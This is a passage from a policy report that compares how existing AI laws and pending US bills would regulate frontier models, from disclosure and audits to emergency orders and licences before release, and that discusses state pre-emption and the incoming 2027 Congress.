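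Two cases also can't show how a licensing agency would behave under a statute, with permanent staff and court oversight. The same administration was fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts, and its leading figures disagreed about whether to regulate AI at all. A calmer government might have handled the same export law better. Even a well-written licence could be open to abuse by a hostile government.

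A licensing law would not automatically remove the government's existing powers to restrict models. Unless Congress limited those powers, a developer could win approval from an AI regulator and still receive an export-control letter from the Commerce Department. The Center for American Progress proposes requiring disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, whichever law it uses.

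## How close do existing laws and current bills come to a licence?

Of the laws in force, China's comes closest to a licence, because companies there must register a chatbot with the government before offering it to the public. The European Union can order a model off the market, but developers can release one without its approval. The United States has state disclosure laws but no federal statute on frontier models. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed measures ranging from safety reports to permits for advanced AI work.

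These measures differ most in how much power they give the government. The weakest only make developers disclose what they know, and slightly stronger ones add an outside audit. Others let a regulator order a developer to correct a fault, or let it block a release and withdraw a model. All of these let a developer go ahead until somebody stops it, whereas a licence would make it wait for permission. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are at the weak end. All three require disclosure, and Illinois also requires a yearly audit.

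### Europe: send a report, then launch

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so this notice can arrive before the model is finished, but the Commission has no power to stop the run.

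The developer must also evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act excuses open-weight developers from some paperwork, unless their models pose systemic risk.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a developer writes a Model Report that describes its tests and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators. It has five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody has been hurt.

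The developer must give the Model Report to the Commission's AI Office by the day it releases the model. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version and follow with the full report up to 15 working days later. A developer in Europe can therefore file and launch on the same day, whereas a company under the American drug law of 1938 had to file its evidence and then wait to see whether officials objected.

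The Commission's main powers therefore apply after release. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act uses the word "request", a developer that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk applications, but did not propose changing these dates for general-purpose models.

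### China: registration before launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and registration for any service offered to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes almost every chatbot. The company tests its model and sends the results, the test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial internet regulator. Provincial officials may run their own tests before passing the case to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. Under Chinese law this is a filing, not a licence, but companies wait until it is complete before they launch. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

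The technical standard behind the assessment has numerical pass marks, which American and European rules for frontier models lack. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

These pass marks cover content, such as political statements, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and do not measure how well a model can break into a network. China has shown that a government can make hundreds of AI products wait for permission without stopping its industry, but the content it tests is fairly easy to score. The rules also exempt models not offered to the public, so a company can use a model internally without registering it.

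### The FRONTIER Act would license the auditors

The most detailed American proposal would license the organisations that check developers, rather than the developers. It began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat). According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It also included third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

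After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors turned the parts dealing with the Commerce Department into the FRONTIER Act, according to a press statement on Capitol Releases. They introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925 with two more sponsors from each party, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives sorts developers into tiers. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model by its release date and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier. Officials could raise these thresholds but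 not lower them, which could become a problem if dangerous models get cheaper to train.

One clause of the bill would create a registration requirement that resembles a licence. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a statement and paying a fee. But the statement would cover only the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting it. Companies that failed to register would face a penalty of $10,000 a day.

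Some of the bill's reporting duties are stronger than those in state laws. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt. It would also have to report any loss of control, a term the bill does not define but that probably covers the July break-in at Hugging Face. If it blacked out part of a published report, it would have to send officials the original.

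The verifiers would have more power than ordinary auditors. To get a licence, a verifier would have to describe its tests and methods and prove that it was independent of the AI industry. It could then see a developer's unredacted records, including those on internal use. At least every six months, it would report simultaneously to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to judge whether the response was adequate.

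The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had checked proved too risky, unless the verifier had recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This is close to the system of private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed, and it would give verifiers a reason to be strict. But developers would still hire the verifiers, and the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed.

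Verifiers would apply a standard much like the FDA's, deciding whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. Without an agreed way to add up a general-purpose model's benefits, a developer might justify a larger chance of disaster by predicting enormous benefits.

The July bill also does not clearly allow officials to order ordinary corrections. A very large developer would risk penalties of up to $1 million a day if it refused to hire a verifier, withheld records from the verifier or failed to answer the verifier's report. The bill sets no penalty for an answer that the verifier considers inadequate. Officials could demand another assessment, but they would need an emergency order to stop the model.

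### How an emergency order would work

On 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If H.R. 9925 had been law then, the commerce secretary could have issued a provisional order after a preliminary judgement that the models posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". To make that judgement, the secretary would have had to see a present or impending risk of a catastrophe, a term the bill defines much as the state laws do.

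Anthropic would normally have had notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The secretary could have skipped this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. The order would have had to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the restrictions and any fix that would work. Congress would have received a copy within three days. In the real case, Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

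Anthropic could then have asked for a hearing, at which the secretary would have had to show that the evidence supported the order. The secretary would have had 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. No court could have reviewed the order until it became final, except on constitutional grounds, and a provisional order can last 45 days. The real controls lasted 18 days, so an order of the same length could have ended before Anthropic had a hearing or court review. Anthropic's quickest remedy would have been to apply to have the order lifted, because the secretary would have had to answer within 14 days. The secretary would not have had to publish the order.

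A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Either kind of order could cover training and internal use as well as release. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could face up to 10 years in prison.

The July text would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. The Commerce Department could no longer use export law for that purpose, which would address much of the criticism of what it did in June. It might still be able to use export law if it cited a lesser national security reason.

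This power to recall a model in an emergency is not a licence, because the developer decides when to release the model and the government has to justify stepping in. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill left the decision to release seriously dangerous models with the companies that made them.

Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor, although she says they are still talking. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the November version still lets the government block dangerous models and relies on private verifiers. It sets no binding federal safety standards, and they consider it the least prescriptive of the three main bills now before Congress. The biggest change is that it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

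### Bills that would let officials block a release

Two proposals from the summer would give officials a similar power. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to remain able to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill appeared on the same day as H.R. 9925 but gives the emergency power to a different department, so Congress would have to choose between the two departments or decide which acts first.

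In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican leader, has been negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would combine a duty of care with a power to block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge a decision in federal court. Stan (2026), drawing on Reuters reporting in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, writes that they had not published a text by mid-September and were still discussing how strong the power should be. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

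The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would go further. On 19 November the sponsors released an outline in which they promised safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed within about two weeks.

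Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Of the bills, this one comes closest to the resident examiners that banks have and that the anonymous framework from November proposed.

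The SAFE draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the resources that go into developing them. Drug regulators have no need for such a power. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people.

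Whether the SAFE Act amounts to a licence depends on what a developer may do while the evaluators are still working. If it may release its model unless the secretary objects, the law would resemble the drug law of 1938. If it must first show officials that the model meets the government's standards and get their agreement, the law would in effect require a licence.

### Permission in advance

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest example of a licence for frontier models, because a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on private verifiers for testing, but the government could refuse approval.

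The MONITOR Act would make waiting for a review a legal duty, whereas the Trump administration's current review is voluntary on paper and its rules are secret. That would be a big change, although Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The weight of that duty would depend on how long a review could take and on whether a missed deadline counted as approval or refusal.

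A bill to create an AI Safety Board would instead give officials 45 days of access to a model. They could use that time to look for dangers, but this would amount to an approval process only if they could also refuse permission.

The Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) would require permission much earlier. Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders want a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for work on "advanced" AI. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), permit holders would have to give the department complete access to their computer systems and buildings. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison, and employees could be barred from the industry for 10 years.

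The head of the new department would decide what counted as "advanced" and could change the definition as the technology developed. This would help the law keep up with cheaper training methods, which H.R. 9925 might fail to do, but it would also make it hard for a company to know a year ahead whether its work would need a permit. Wilkins notes that it is not yet clear whether more moderate Democrats will support the bill.

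### The measures compared

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026. "Not reported" means that public accounts of the bill do not mention the point.

| Measure | Status | Strongest power | Testing before release | Reporting | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Restrict, withdraw or recall | Required | To the Commission | Not applicable |
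| China's Interim Measures | In force since August 2023 | Registration before public launch | Required, mainly for content | To the regulator | Not applicable |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, partly replaced by FRONTIER | Audit by licensed verifiers | Under the developer's own framework | Public and to CAISI | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | In committee | Emergency order | Under the developer's framework, with federal minimums | Public and to Commerce | Overrides laws on disclosure, audits and incidents |
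| FRONTIER Act, November | Revised by Trahan | Power to block | Assessment by private verifiers | Not reported in detail | Keeps stronger laws |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Emergency shutdown | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Senate negotiators' draft | No text by mid-September | Power to block | Expected, but disputed | Not reported | Overrides |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Power to block | By government evaluators | Required | Keeps stronger laws |
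| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Approval before release | By private verifiers | Not reported | Keeps stronger laws |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Introduced | Permit for advanced work | Not reported | Full access for the department | Not reported |

Most of the measures include testing and reporting. But the EU and Chinese rules, and H.R. 9925 as introduced, contain no access duty, which would make a developer offer its models widely or at an affordable price. Accounts of the other bills mention no such duty either. The only provision in H.R. 9925 about who may use a model would let an emergency order cut off "particular persons or categories of persons", much as the export controls did with foreigners in June.

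The thresholds also differ. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but outside H.R. 9925. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules, finds that governments disagree on key definitions and scope. It warns that such seemingly small details have often held up legislation.

### Should federal law replace state law?

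Pre-emption is among the most disputed parts of these bills. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but left states free to regulate how people use AI. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that the federal government could carry out such standards better. State attorneys general would still have been able to enforce them.

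Developers have reason to want a single set of rules. They release a model in every state at once, so the strictest state could in effect decide for the whole country. The problem would be greatest with licences, because waiting for several approvals could delay a release by months, while sending the same incident report to several governments is only a nuisance.

Critics of the June draft replied that Congress was offering too little in exchange. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum set by states into a national maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a federal standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it replaces. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet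 proposed, but that its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good.

The July bill narrowed the clause to three subjects on which states could not impose new obligations on developers: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the sponsors were targeting the three states' frontier laws. States would have kept their child-protection laws, their general consumer and privacy laws, and their control over the AI their agencies buy. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but endorsed this version.

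However, the July clause was harsher in one respect, because it had no end date. It would also have taken effect at once, and Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that the market for verifiers would take years to set up. The bill's deadlines support this objection. Large developers would have had a year to publish their federal frameworks, so California's requirement could have lapsed a year before anything replaced it. Officials would have had 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and developers could have waited another year after the first suitable verifier got its licence. A simple fix would be to keep each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

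The same clause would have stopped states from requiring developers to get certification or "other approval" for catastrophic risk before releasing a model. Congress would not have created a federal licence in place of state ones.

By September, a coalition of advocacy groups was asking the Senate, in a letter published by ARI, for a strong national minimum that states could exceed. The Senate negotiators' draft would still have overridden state laws at that point. The revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act all leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

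The president has tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal funds. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them. Five House Democrats have introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal the order, according to Rep. Don Beyer's office (*Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation to Repeal White House*).

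### What changes in January 2027?

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and every bill it has not passed will expire, including H.R. 9925 and H.R. 10538. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will get a new number and start again in committee.

The new majority will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings and votes. Thune and Cruz will lose that control in the Senate. Cruz used it last summer to cancel a committee session for amending and voting on legislation before the August recess, because he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Democratic chairs will also be able to order companies and officials to produce documents, which could reveal the secret rules for the White House's reviews. Bills that override state law will probably be harder to pass.

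Democrats do not agree on what to pass instead. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI development at the top of the party's agenda, according to Wilkins, while Trahan's bill would not even set binding safety standards. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a law will need some Republican support. Trump could also veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act is therefore worth more than one vote, because it is the only one of the three main bills with a Republican sponsor.

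The election does not change the existing rules until a new law passes. The state laws remain in force, the June order still describes federal review as voluntary, and the Commerce Department keeps its export powers. The administration is also acting without Congress. Its SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues.

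A new law would also take time to work. Under the SAFE draft, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other requirements would begin 18 months after the bill was signed. If Trump signed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028.
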